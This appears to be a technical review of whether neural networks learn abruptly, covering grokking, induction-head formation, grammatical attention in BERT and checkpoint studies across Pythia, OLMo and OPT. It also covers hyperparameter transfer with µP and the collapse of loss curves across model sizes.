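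Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as the gradual growth of a mechanism followed by a cleanup, rather than a sudden shift. This description fits the long middle phase well. But the slope of restricted loss also changed when test loss began to fall, and the weights concentrated sharply on a few frequencies during the cleanup. The network's internals therefore changed faster at that point too, so the jump was not only a result of what the researchers measured.

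In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why a network gives up its memorised answers when it already fits the training data perfectly. They call the network's internal mechanisms circuits, and describe a circuit as efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. Weight decay favours efficient circuits, so if a general solution is more efficient than memorisation but slower to learn, the network memorises first and later shifts to the general solution. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, grokking disappeared when both were learned at the same speed, or when the general one was less efficient.

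The theory also predicts a critical dataset size at which memorising and learning a general rule are equally efficient. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the weights needed for a general rule stay the same size however many examples it covers. This critical size resembles that of a Bayesian transition, because one solution replaces another as the data grow, but here the solutions are compared by weight size rather than free energy.

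Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers, mainly on the same addition task. They took a network that had generalised perfectly and trained it further on a subset of the examples it had already seen. When the subset was smaller than the critical size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. They call this collapse "ungrokking". As they had predicted, the size at which it happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

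They also trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. In at least six, accuracy rose late in training and ended at a middling level. Many others stayed at similar levels for millions of epochs before generalising fully. These results are impressive for a theory of grokking because the researchers predicted both effects before looking for them. The rise to middling accuracy was a weaker test, since the theory allowed for it but did not require it.

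Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, though. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularisation, but other networks have grokked without any, including those that Kumar and colleagues used to argue for a lazy-to-rich transition. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent tends towards efficient circuits even without weight decay, which would make the same switch happen more slowly.

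Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark (2023) produced grokking on non-algorithmic tasks by starting networks with very large weights. According to Varma and colleagues, such a network memorises quickly, but regularisation takes a long time to shrink its weights to the range where it generalises. Keeping the weights in that range from the start removes the delay. Varma and colleagues accept this explanation for non-algorithmic tasks, where large weights would cause the slow learning that their theory requires. They think something else slows learning of the general solution in modular arithmetic.

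### Whether grokking occurs in pretraining

According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), grokking was first reported in a two-layer transformer, and some people suspected that the architecture caused it until researchers observed it in other kinds of networks.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) claims to find grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It tracked the loss on particular training texts across the model's checkpoints and compared it with benchmark performance. Benchmark performance kept improving after the model had fitted those texts, and the model fitted different groups of texts at different times. The paper interprets this as many local episodes of grokking, spread out over pretraining.

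This is weaker than the evidence from modular addition, where the test problems follow the same rule as the training examples. A late improvement on those problems must mean that the network has found the rule. A language model keeps reading new text after it has fitted an old passage, and the new text can improve its benchmark scores without any delayed generalisation from the old. To establish grokking in a language model, researchers would need to find a memorising mechanism and a general one for the same task, and show that the second replaced the first.

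Language models also see most of their text only once, which makes a long delay unlikely. Varma and colleagues add that grokking depends on a gap between a cluster of memorising circuits, which are learned quickly, and a cluster of generalising circuits, which are learned slowly. Language modelling draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and the circuits involved probably span a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies. Without a gap between two clusters, training would not produce a single sharp switch from memorising to generalising.

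But networks can undergo abrupt transitions without grokking. When Nanda and colleagues gave their modular addition networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss vanished, and so did the delay between memorising and generalising. Both losses still fell sharply after some number of epochs. Pretraining could likewise involve abrupt learning of some skills without grokking in the usual sense.

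### Grammar in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) report the best intervention on a transition in a model trained on natural language. They trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer model with about 110 million parameters, on books and Wikipedia. BERT is a masked language model, which fills in words missing from the middle of a text instead of predicting the next one.

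The model's loss dropped steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, at a consistent point in runs with three seeds. At the start of the drop, some attention heads specialised in grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. Soon afterwards the model became much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The changes were still abrupt when the researchers used continuous measures of performance, and when they plotted the changes against the size of the weights instead of training time.

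To test whether the specialised heads mattered, they added a term to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{MLM}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in D(i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between the two words in either direction of the network's analysis. A positive $\lambda$ discourages attention to grammatical neighbours and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, the averages over three seeds were:

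| Grammatical attention | Loss | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

A model without the specialised heads still knew some grammar, since it scored above the 50% that guessing would give on the grammar test. But it showed no clear jump in grammatical attention or ability. Blocking the internal change prevented the later change in behaviour, which is much stronger evidence of a causal link than the order of the two events. Encouraging the heads to form did not raise final accuracy, so they appear to be necessary for the jump but not sufficient for good grammar.

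Discouraging grammatical attention briefly made the transition come sooner and larger once the researchers stopped. Discouraging it for longer delayed and weakened the transition, until eventually it did not happen at all. By then the model had adopted another strategy, marked by an earlier drop in loss at around step 6,000. Models did worst when the researchers stopped discouraging grammatical attention in the middle of that drop.

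So one transition can compete with another as well as depend on it. If an early transition can prevent a later one, a small change in early training could alter which transitions a larger model goes through. But the evidence comes from one architecture with three seeds, and the small benefit from the best early intervention was no longer significant after longer training.

### Factual recall and hidden steps

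In *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (2025), Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers on made-up biographies. The networks first learned general statistics, such as which answers are common, and then stopped improving for a while before they could recall facts about particular people. The attention circuits needed for recall formed during this plateau. Supplying a network with attention patterns from one that had already passed the plateau made the plateau shorter, much as clamping did for induction heads.

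In a second paper from the same year, *The Emergence of Sparse Attention*, Zucchet and other colleagues studied how attention comes to focus on the few tokens that matter. This focus took longer to emerge when there were more tokens to search through, and much less time when the data contained repetition. Repetition gives a half-formed mechanism more consistent feedback, which helps it develop while it is still nearly useless. Developers usually remove repeated text from their training data, so they may be unknowingly delaying some transitions.

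All these transitions show up in the loss or in a test that researchers chose because they knew what to look for. Sara Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for transitions without specifying the skills beforehand. They split the change in each example's loss according to the directions in which the weights were moving, then grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways. In small models trained on arithmetic and on natural language, they found groups of related examples that the models learned abruptly while the total loss fell smoothly.

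This fits the quantization model, which proposes that a smooth curve is the sum of many small transitions. A search through many groups is bound to find some curves that look like steps, so the abruptness alone would be weak evidence. The groups also correspond to recognisable skills, which is more persuasive. The method still doesn't establish what share of learning happens in steps, because examples that fit no clear group may have improved gradually.

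Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also report a transition that the loss curve does not reveal. Their model had 3.6 million parameters and learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Early in training, its output changed from fragments to coherent words, and word length and vocabulary changed at the same point. They did not intervene on the transition, though, and counts of correct words can exaggerate a gradual change. If accuracy per character rises from 80% to 90%, and errors are independent, the share of correct five-letter words rises from 33% to 59%.

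### Whether better settings would remove the jumps

Networks may learn abruptly only because researchers train them badly. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's results support this view, since whether grokking occurred depended on the size of the weights. Michael Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, found that some runs pass through slow detours that others avoid, and that changes to the architecture or the training settings can create or remove these detours. Large developers put a lot of effort into these choices. If bad training is the cause, abrupt learning should become rarer as training methods improve.

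The experiments support the objection much better for delays than for abruptness. Nanda and colleagues removed the delay in grokking by adding data, but the sharp fall in loss remained. In Olsson and colleagues' experiment, a better-suited architecture made the transition happen earlier without making it gradual. When Singh and colleagues supplied the work of their network's first layer, the network learned faster and the drop in loss became sharper. The drop became smooth only when they supplied so much of the mechanism that the remaining part didn't depend on anything still to be learned. No ordinary choice of optimiser or initial weights would supply that much.

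BERT also provides some evidence against the objection. Angelica Chen and colleagues saw jumps with a largely standard training recipe, and found similar ones in other researchers' reproductions of BERT. Their best early intervention slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps but also made the jump in grammatical attention larger, so better training is evidently not always smoother. Similarly, the very rich image networks that Atanasov and colleagues studied performed well despite long plateaus.

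The objection still has some merit when it comes to architecture. A smeared key builds part of the induction mechanism into the network, and a network with the whole mechanism built in would not go through a transition to learn it. Future architectures could remove some transitions this way, but they could also make complicated new mechanisms learnable, and those might form abruptly.

Settings could also affect when the induction transition happens. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the start of the transition. They found no scheduled change that would explain the transition itself, and one-layer models on the same schedule did not go through it. But they trained each model only once, so the experiment cannot separate the schedule's effect on timing from chance differences between runs.

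### From causes to frequency

Small models are good for finding causes because researchers can retrain them many times and change one thing at a time. The results are good evidence that abrupt learning is real. Mechanisms with interdependent parts can form suddenly, and blocking or completing those parts changes the transition as expected if the interdependence makes it abrupt.

These experiments were not designed to measure how often such mechanisms form in large models. Nanda and colleagues chose a task that a single circuit can solve. Singh and colleagues designed theirs so that the network had to learn from its context, and Angelica Chen and colleagues investigated a drop that was already visible in the loss. Cases chosen because they contain jumps provide little evidence of how common jumps are. The kind of search Kangaslahti and colleagues used is more suitable, but it would have to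 work on much larger models and also account for gradual learning.

The mechanism behind a transition could change with model size even if its outward signs do not. Olsson and colleagues found the same rise in in-context learning, by about the same amount, from their smallest multi-layer models up to 13 billion parameters. The simplest explanation is that the same mechanism causes the rise at every size. But larger models have more heads, and therefore more room for other mechanisms that combine several layers. If these form at the same time as induction heads, they could account for most of the improvement above some size. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility but could not rule it out because they had not removed heads from their full-scale models.

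## Checkpoints compared across model sizes

When developers train models of different sizes on the same data and save checkpoints throughout training, researchers can test whether a transition recurs in the larger models, when it happens and how abrupt it is. These comparisons give the most direct evidence on whether transitions persist, but they depend heavily on when the developers saved the checkpoints.

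### The model families

Most of this research uses Pythia. Its ten models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text, about 2.1 million per step. EleutherAI saved the weights at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, which makes 154 checkpoints per model.

That spacing is fine enough to track slow changes but too coarse to track how induction heads form. Steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 correspond to 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 billion tokens, so only one Pythia checkpoint falls in the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported. A change that took 1.5 billion tokens could look as sudden as one that took 10 million.

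OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has much longer training runs. Its second generation, OLMo-2, includes models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens. However, the first OLMo models have a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point out in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that the earliest checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

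The largest models in any of these comparisons belong to OPT, a family that Meta released in 2022, with up to 175 billion parameters.

### Models of different sizes at the same loss

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) compared six OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to find out whether a small and a large model behave alike when they predict text equally well. They measured prediction quality by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 (a loss of about 2.08 nats) means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

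The study tracked the models' predictions for about 100,000 individual tokens from books. For most groups of tokens, the curves for different model sizes overlapped when plotted against overall perplexity. The models' average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, with two worked examples in each prompt, also depended on perplexity and hardly at all on size.

On some tokens, however, the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse after the first tenth of its training and did not recover. Larger models also got worse on these tokens, but later improved. Xia and colleagues also generated text to which the smallest model assigned a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was grammatical but often made little sense. The models at first became better at predicting such text, and then the larger ones became worse at it while the smallest did not. So the larger models seem to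 go through the same stages as the small ones and then continue beyond them.

Xia and colleagues report no phase change in anything they examined. Performance improved smoothly over training even on six tasks where the final models showed a jump between sizes. This is reasonable evidence against large, late jumps in average performance, but not against early or narrow ones. The first checkpoint came after about 1 billion tokens for the smallest model but about 8 billion for the three largest, so any transition in those three at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would have ended before their first checkpoint.

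### The same circuits at similar token counts

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal workings of Pythia models on four simple tasks. One was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another was to give an end date after 1732 for a war that began in 1732. The other two tested whether the models chose pronouns that fit a person's name and verbs that agree with their subjects.

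For each task and checkpoint, the study searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside the circuit was corrupted. It did this for models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only performance for models of up to 12 billion.

In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. "Name-mover" heads, which copy the correct name into the answer, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Performance on the tasks rose at the same time or shortly afterwards. Larger models did not necessarily learn sooner. On the task with John and Mary, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters were fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same rate as the one with 160 million.

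The method for solving this task was also similar across sizes. Some heads work out which name to avoid, and others then copy the remaining name or suppress the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the models' performance depended on each step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores stayed fairly high and stable once the circuit had formed. There were small differences. For example, the larger circuits used a type of head that detects repeated names, but the 160-million-parameter model's circuit did not. Larger models also tended to use larger circuits.

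Individual heads were much less stable than the method. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance hardly changed. A test of behaviour would miss this abrupt internal change, and researchers who follow a single head could mistake its replacement for the loss of the method.

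Tigges and colleagues provide the best evidence that particular mechanisms recur in larger models, because they identified the components and tested their effects. Their evidence on whether these mechanisms develop abruptly is weaker, because they rescaled each component's score relative to its own values over training, and the saved checkpoints are too far apart to show how long the early rises took. They also found that the heads suppressing repeated names developed at different speeds in different models.

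### How much depends on the seed

All the original Pythia models read their data in the same order, so a few influential documents could in principle have triggered the same change in each. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made this explanation much less likely by training nine more versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with new initial weights and differently shuffled data. With the originals, this gives ten runs at each size.

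Accuracy on the easier benchmarks began to improve around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, across seeds and model sizes. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender and, at the same time, shifted suddenly towards words that refer to men.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information from the models' internal activations. The probes' accuracy over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes. This is weaker evidence about timing than it sounds, because the calculation combines seven tasks of different difficulty, and in most of them accuracy rises early and then levels off. Two models' accuracies could therefore correlate strongly even if their transitions were some distance apart in training.

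Van der Wal and colleagues looked for stages in the weights themselves by giving an algorithm statistics such as the weights' size and spread. The algorithm sorted each run's checkpoints into five states. The average boundaries between states fell at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000 for the 14-million-parameter models, and at about 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000 for the 160-million-parameter models.

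The later boundaries are fairly similar, but the researchers had chosen five states for every size. Cutting a 143,000-step run into five equal parts would put the boundaries at about 29,000, 57,000, 86,000 and 114,000. The similarity may therefore show only that the weights drift steadily in models of each size. (Statistics of this kind may still be useful. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, links changes in the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions, to grokking and other phenomena.)

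Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, had spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. Their weights began to follow a different sequence of states long before their accuracy fell. But the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final result reliably, so it gave little useful warning. Even without those two runs, the 410-million-parameter models varied most in when they changed state. It's hard to tell whether larger models are generally less predictable, because nobody repeated the experiment with the bigger Pythia models. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but has not released the checkpoints.

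### Features and representations

Circuits for chosen tasks cover only a small part of what a model learns. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues searched more broadly for features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable patterns, such as plural nouns or the names of magazines. They used a crosscoder, a network that breaks down the activations from many checkpoints into one shared set of features. The strength of each feature at each checkpoint shows when the feature forms.

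They applied this to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints. In both models, most features that were not present at the start began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models had mainly learned how common individual tokens and pairs of tokens are. Many features also changed direction around this point, ending up almost perpendicular to their earlier directions.

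"Around step 1,000" is as precise as these checkpoints allow, because the checkpoints on either side are at steps 512 and 2,000. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was a modest 0.31 in a sample of 100 features.

In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features involved in induction appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or about 21 to 210 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared much earlier in Tigges and colleagues' study. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a head can start copying repeated text long before the model has formed all the specialised features that take part in it. But the timing of induction clearly depends on what researchers measure, so they need to use the same measure at every model size. Ge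 and colleagues' study does this, but for only two sizes.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured a broader property, the number of directions a model uses to represent text. They collected the final-layer activations for the last token of 15,000 passages and calculated the share $p_i$ of the variance along each principal direction. The effective number of directions is

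$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

If four directions have equal shares, the result is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

In Pythia and OLMo-2 models, this number fell quickly at first, then grew, sometimes two- or threefold, and later fell again. The loss declined almost steadily throughout. Li and colleagues found the same order of phases in models ranging from fewer than 1 billion to 12 billion parameters.

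The phases also coincided with changes in the models' behaviour. While the number of directions grew, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly only near the start of the second contraction, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases.

These are transitions only in the broad sense, because the geometry changes direction slowly. The first contraction happens while the learning rate is rising, so the schedule may contribute to it. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model went through further expansion and contraction late in its run. Longer training may therefore add stages even without a larger model.

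### Predicting when induction heads form

The strongest test of timing would be to predict a transition from a model's settings before training it. Aoyama and colleagues derived a formula for this from 35 models of 50 million to about 7 billion parameters. They trained the models of up to 350 million parameters themselves, on 1 billion tokens each, and used Pythia models for the rest.

They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly its heads attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. This score stays low, rises quickly and then levels off. They fitted straight lines to the three parts of the curve and took the first bend as the start of the transition. If $B$ is the number of sequences in each batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence, the transition starts after about

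$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

training steps. Each step covers $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens is

$$N=UBC=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

For sequences of 1,024 tokens and a batch of 16 sequences, the formula puts the transition at about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With a batch of 512, it puts the transition at about 780 steps, or 407 million tokens. The larger batch therefore brings the transition much earlier in steps but much later in tokens.

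The formula leaves out model size because it had no significant effect, though a moderate effect is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for the size exponent runs from about −0.13 to 0.125, so a model a hundred times larger could start the transition after anywhere from 0.55 to 1.8 times as many steps. Even at 1.8 times as many, the transition would start early in a long training run. All the models with a billion parameters or more came from Pythia and used the same batch size and sequence length, so they can't be used to test whether those two settings have the same effect in large models.

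The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because the number of tokens per step varied about 4,000-fold and is part of both quantities. Predicting the number of steps in models left out of the fit is a fairer test, and the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance there, which is still very good. The timing also varied little across three seeds in the six repeated settings.

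The formula puts the start of the transition in Pythia at about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues say the heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens. Much of the difference is probably due to definitions, because Aoyama and colleagues date the start from the first bend in the curve, when the heads are still weak. There is also some room for error because the nearest checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512.

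In Pythia, the learning rate stops rising at about step 2,000, close to when induction heads form, so the schedule might explain why every size goes through the transition at the same time. But in Aoyama and colleagues' own runs, the learning rate always stopped rising after 10 million tokens, while the start of the transition, calculated with the formula, ranges from 16 million to 407 million tokens across the six settings with repeated seeds. The end of the rise in learning rate therefore can't determine the timing in those settings.

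Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the attention score rise faster during the transition but had no significant effect on when the transition started. With too little repetition, induction heads did not form at all. In a further experiment with 60 small models, how reliably a repeated token was followed by the same token as before mattered more than how often tokens were repeated.

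Induction heads did not form on ordinary text when sequences were 16 tokens or shorter, perhaps because short passages contain too few repetitions. But in a replication note in Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reports that models easily learned induction on a synthetic dataset with only four tokens of context.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that longer contexts slow the transition, as do Zucchet and colleagues in their work on sparse attention. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer sequences have opposing effects because they provide more tokens per step and more repetition, but also more irrelevant tokens to search through. The first two effects seem to dominate in ordinary language modelling, and the third in artificial recall tasks.

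The formula may also fail for very large batches. Increasing the batch size beyond about 128 sequences brought the transition forward much less. If the number of steps before the transition eventually stops falling, the number of tokens will grow in proportion to the batch size, and the formula will predict the transition too early.

### Why the choice of clock matters

Two models can go through a transition after the same number of tokens but very different amounts of compute. Every Pythia model uses the same batch size, so comparing them by tokens or by steps gives the same result. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so after 2 billion tokens Pythia-6.9B has used about 43 times as much compute as Pythia-160M. If both models go through a transition at that point, it appears much later for the larger model on a plot against compute.

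Two billion tokens is 0.7% of Pythia's training run but only 0.05% of a 4-trillion-token run. Researchers who save a checkpoint at every 1% of training will miss the transition in both.

Xia and colleagues found that models of different sizes behave alike at equal loss, while Tigges and colleagues found that mechanisms form at equal token counts. Larger models generally reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so the two rules cannot both hold exactly throughout training. They may apply to different kinds of learning. Induction heads and name-movers are simple mechanisms that form early, before the models' losses have separated much. Xia and colleagues' larger models consistently did better at equal token counts on a set of 74 tasks, but average scores on those tasks depend on many abilities, some of which improve much later.

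Tigges and colleagues suggest that the quantization model could explain the agreement in token counts, because models trained on the same text see examples of each skill at the same rate, whatever their size. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. It is based on the number of examples, so by itself it doesn't explain why changing the batch size changes the number of tokens needed.

### The evidence side by side

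| Study | Same transition? | Same timing? | Same abruptness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, 125M–175B | No transition found, but the first checkpoints come late | Behaviour mostly matches at equal loss | Gradual at every size |
| Tigges and colleagues, 70M–2.8B (behaviour to 12B) | Yes, with similar types of head and a similar method | Yes, roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens | Unclear; some heads develop at different speeds |
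| Van der Wal and colleagues, 14M–410M | Similar learning phases across ten seeds | Yes for the first gains, near step 1,000; less so for later changes in the weights | Not measured directly |
| Ge and colleagues, 160M and 6.9B | Yes, most features start to form after a similar early phase | Yes, near step 1,000 | Mixed; some features form abruptly and others gradually |
| Li and colleagues, under 1B to 12B | Yes, three geometric phases | Same order of phases | Slow changes in geometry, with a sudden rise on one benchmark |
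| Aoyama and colleagues, 50M–7B | Yes, induction heads | Yes, with no significant effect of size at the same settings | Depends on sequence length and repetition |

M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. Five of the six studies use Pythia models, so they are not fully independent. The studies agree most on early timing, and that agreement is hard to dismiss because it holds across several kinds of measurement and different seeds. None of them properly compares how long the same transition takes in small and large models.

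### From these families to frontier models

Researchers have done their more detailed analyses on smaller models. OPT reaches 175 billion parameters, but Xia and colleagues studied only its predictions. The geometric measurements stop at 12 billion parameters, the feature tracking at 6.9 billion and the full circuit analysis at 2.8 billion. No comparable series of checkpoints from a frontier model appears to be public, so any claim about how transitions happen in such a model is an extrapolation.

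It seems fairly safe to expect induction heads to keep forming in larger transformers of the same general design, even if the exact token count at which they form shifts. They have formed in models of many sizes, under different seeds and settings, and they are useful for almost any text.

Extrapolating from small models to larger ones is much riskier for complicated abilities. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could learn, so that they could compare models of different sizes. This choice favours mechanisms that small models already have, which makes agreement across sizes more likely. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would show different trends.

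Evidence on how abrupt the transitions are may be the easiest gap to fill, at least for early transitions. At Pythia's batch size, training on 5 billion tokens takes about 2,400 steps, so saving the weights every 50 steps would produce 48 checkpoints, about a third as many as EleutherAI released for each model. Late transitions are harder to catch because nobody knows in advance when to save more often.

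## Loss curves and training settings carried from small models to large

Developers can't afford to try many settings at full size, so they routinely tune a small model and scale its settings up by a rule. They often also predict how well the large model will perform before training it. If large networks learned in a fundamentally different way, these rules and predictions should fail. Where they work, they are evidence that the training dynamics of small models carry over to large ones, at least those that affect the loss.

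### Learning rates that transfer

Under ordinary settings, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. µP largely prevents this by keeping the amount of feature learning constant as width grows. In 2021 Greg Yang and colleagues used µP to develop µTransfer, in which developers find the best learning rate on a narrow "proxy" model and reuse it for a much wider one.

With Adam, µP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width. Otherwise one step would change a wide layer's activations too much, for the same reason that the logits of wide networks can grow too large. The embedding layer looks up one vector per token and doesn't sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay the same. When the width increases from 256 to 4,096, µP therefore divides only the hidden layers' rate by 16.

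Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μpscaling Small Models*, prove that a network widened by copying its units can train exactly as the narrow one does if its learning rates are rescaled. Take the two-weight network $f=ab$ and replace its one hidden unit with ten copies, each with weights $a$ and $b/10$. The output is unchanged. Each copy of $a$ has a tenth of the original gradient, so its learning rate has to be ten times higher. Each copy of $b$ has the original gradient but needs to move only a tenth as far, so its learning rate has to be ten times lower. With these rates the wide network computes the same function as the narrow one at every step, so its S-curve rises at the same time. Ma and colleagues extend the result to most standard architectures and to Adam, with scaling rules closely related to µP.

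So extra width need not alter a transition. But in practice, wide networks start from independent random weights, while networks with copied weights stay in a small part of the available weight space. Ma and colleagues have to add noise to the copied weights before the network can use its extra capacity.

The reason µTransfer works is also less clear than it once seemed. According to Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, the derivation of µP assumes few training steps relative to the width, updates that line up fully with the activations, and a dataset that doesn't grow with the model. Language-model training breaks all three assumptions. They found four differences between µP and the standard parameterisation, trained GPT-style models with all 16 combinations, and traced nearly all of µP's advantage to the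 embedding layer. In their version of the standard parameterisation, the embedding's learning rate shrinks with width like the others, which makes training unstable. Correcting that one rate made the standard parameterisation transfer about as well as µP.

The best learning rate is a single number, and two networks can share it while learning different things. Successful transfer of a learning rate from a small model to a large one is therefore limited evidence that the two models learn in similar ways.

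Deeper models need a further rule because each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model changes more in one step unless each layer contributes less. CompleteP, a 2025 extension of µP, scales the settings for both width and depth. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found CompleteP more efficient and more reliable than µP for a family of language models that ranged from 13 to 40 layers.

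### Networks of different widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained µP networks of many widths, mostly without repeating data, and checked whether the networks changed in the same way during training. This comparison covered much more than learning rates.

Above a certain width, networks had nearly the same loss curve as much wider ones, and harder tasks required greater width. On CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, 128 channels were enough for a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, networks needed a width of about 512 over four passes with heavily altered images. Transformers needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. That is a realistic width, since GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

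The wide networks also gave similar outputs on individual test examples throughout training, and had similar internal representations and attention patterns. This is stronger evidence than matching loss curves, because two networks can have the same average loss and make different mistakes.

On ImageNet and on text, the narrower networks eventually fell behind, and the gap grew smoothly with further training. Part of the gap came from the random initial weights. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removes this part, but the average still did worse than one wide network. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the "bias of narrower width". In narrow networks, it was much larger than the part due to initialization. When they trained on a smaller dataset many times over, training performance differed between widths even among the widest networks.

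This suggests that small models are a good guide to transitions early in training and a worse one later. Induction heads form early, and the comparisons of Pythia models found them at similar token counts across sizes, which is consistent with networks of different widths still developing in the same way at that stage. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the theory of infinitely wide feature-learning networks could explain induction heads, though they did not test this. A transition late in a long run would come after the narrow networks had diverged from the wider ones.

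### Loss curves that collapse onto one

In practice, developers train larger models on more data, rather than widening a model and keeping the length of training fixed. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, and their result is probably the most striking evidence that learning looks the same at different scales.

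They first estimated how many tokens make the best use of compute for a model with $p$ parameters. This number, $t^\star(p)$, grows as $p^\gamma$. They trained each model for that long and rescaled its loss curve:

$$\ell(x)=\frac{L(x\,t^\star)-L_0}{L(t^\star)-L_0}$$

Here $x$ is the fraction of training completed, and $L_0$ is the estimated irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model. The numerator is the loss that a larger model or more data could still remove, and the denominator is the same quantity at the end of the run, so every rescaled curve ends at 1.

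The curves from different model sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another. This happened for transformers predicting images piece by piece, transformers predicting chess moves, and plain seven-layer networks on an artificial regression task.

A common form of scaling law explains much of this. Suppose that, in suitable units,

$$L(t,p)=L_0+t^{-\mu}+p^{-\nu}$$

so that one part of the loss shrinks with training tokens $t$ and another with parameters $p$. Compute is proportional to $tp$. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of compute gives $\mu t^{-\mu}=\nu p^{-\nu}$, which keeps the two parts in a fixed ratio, $r=\nu/\mu$. Substituting this into the rescaled curve gives

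$$\ell(x)=\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1}$$

Model size cancels out. If both exponents are 0.5, for example, every model's reducible loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value.

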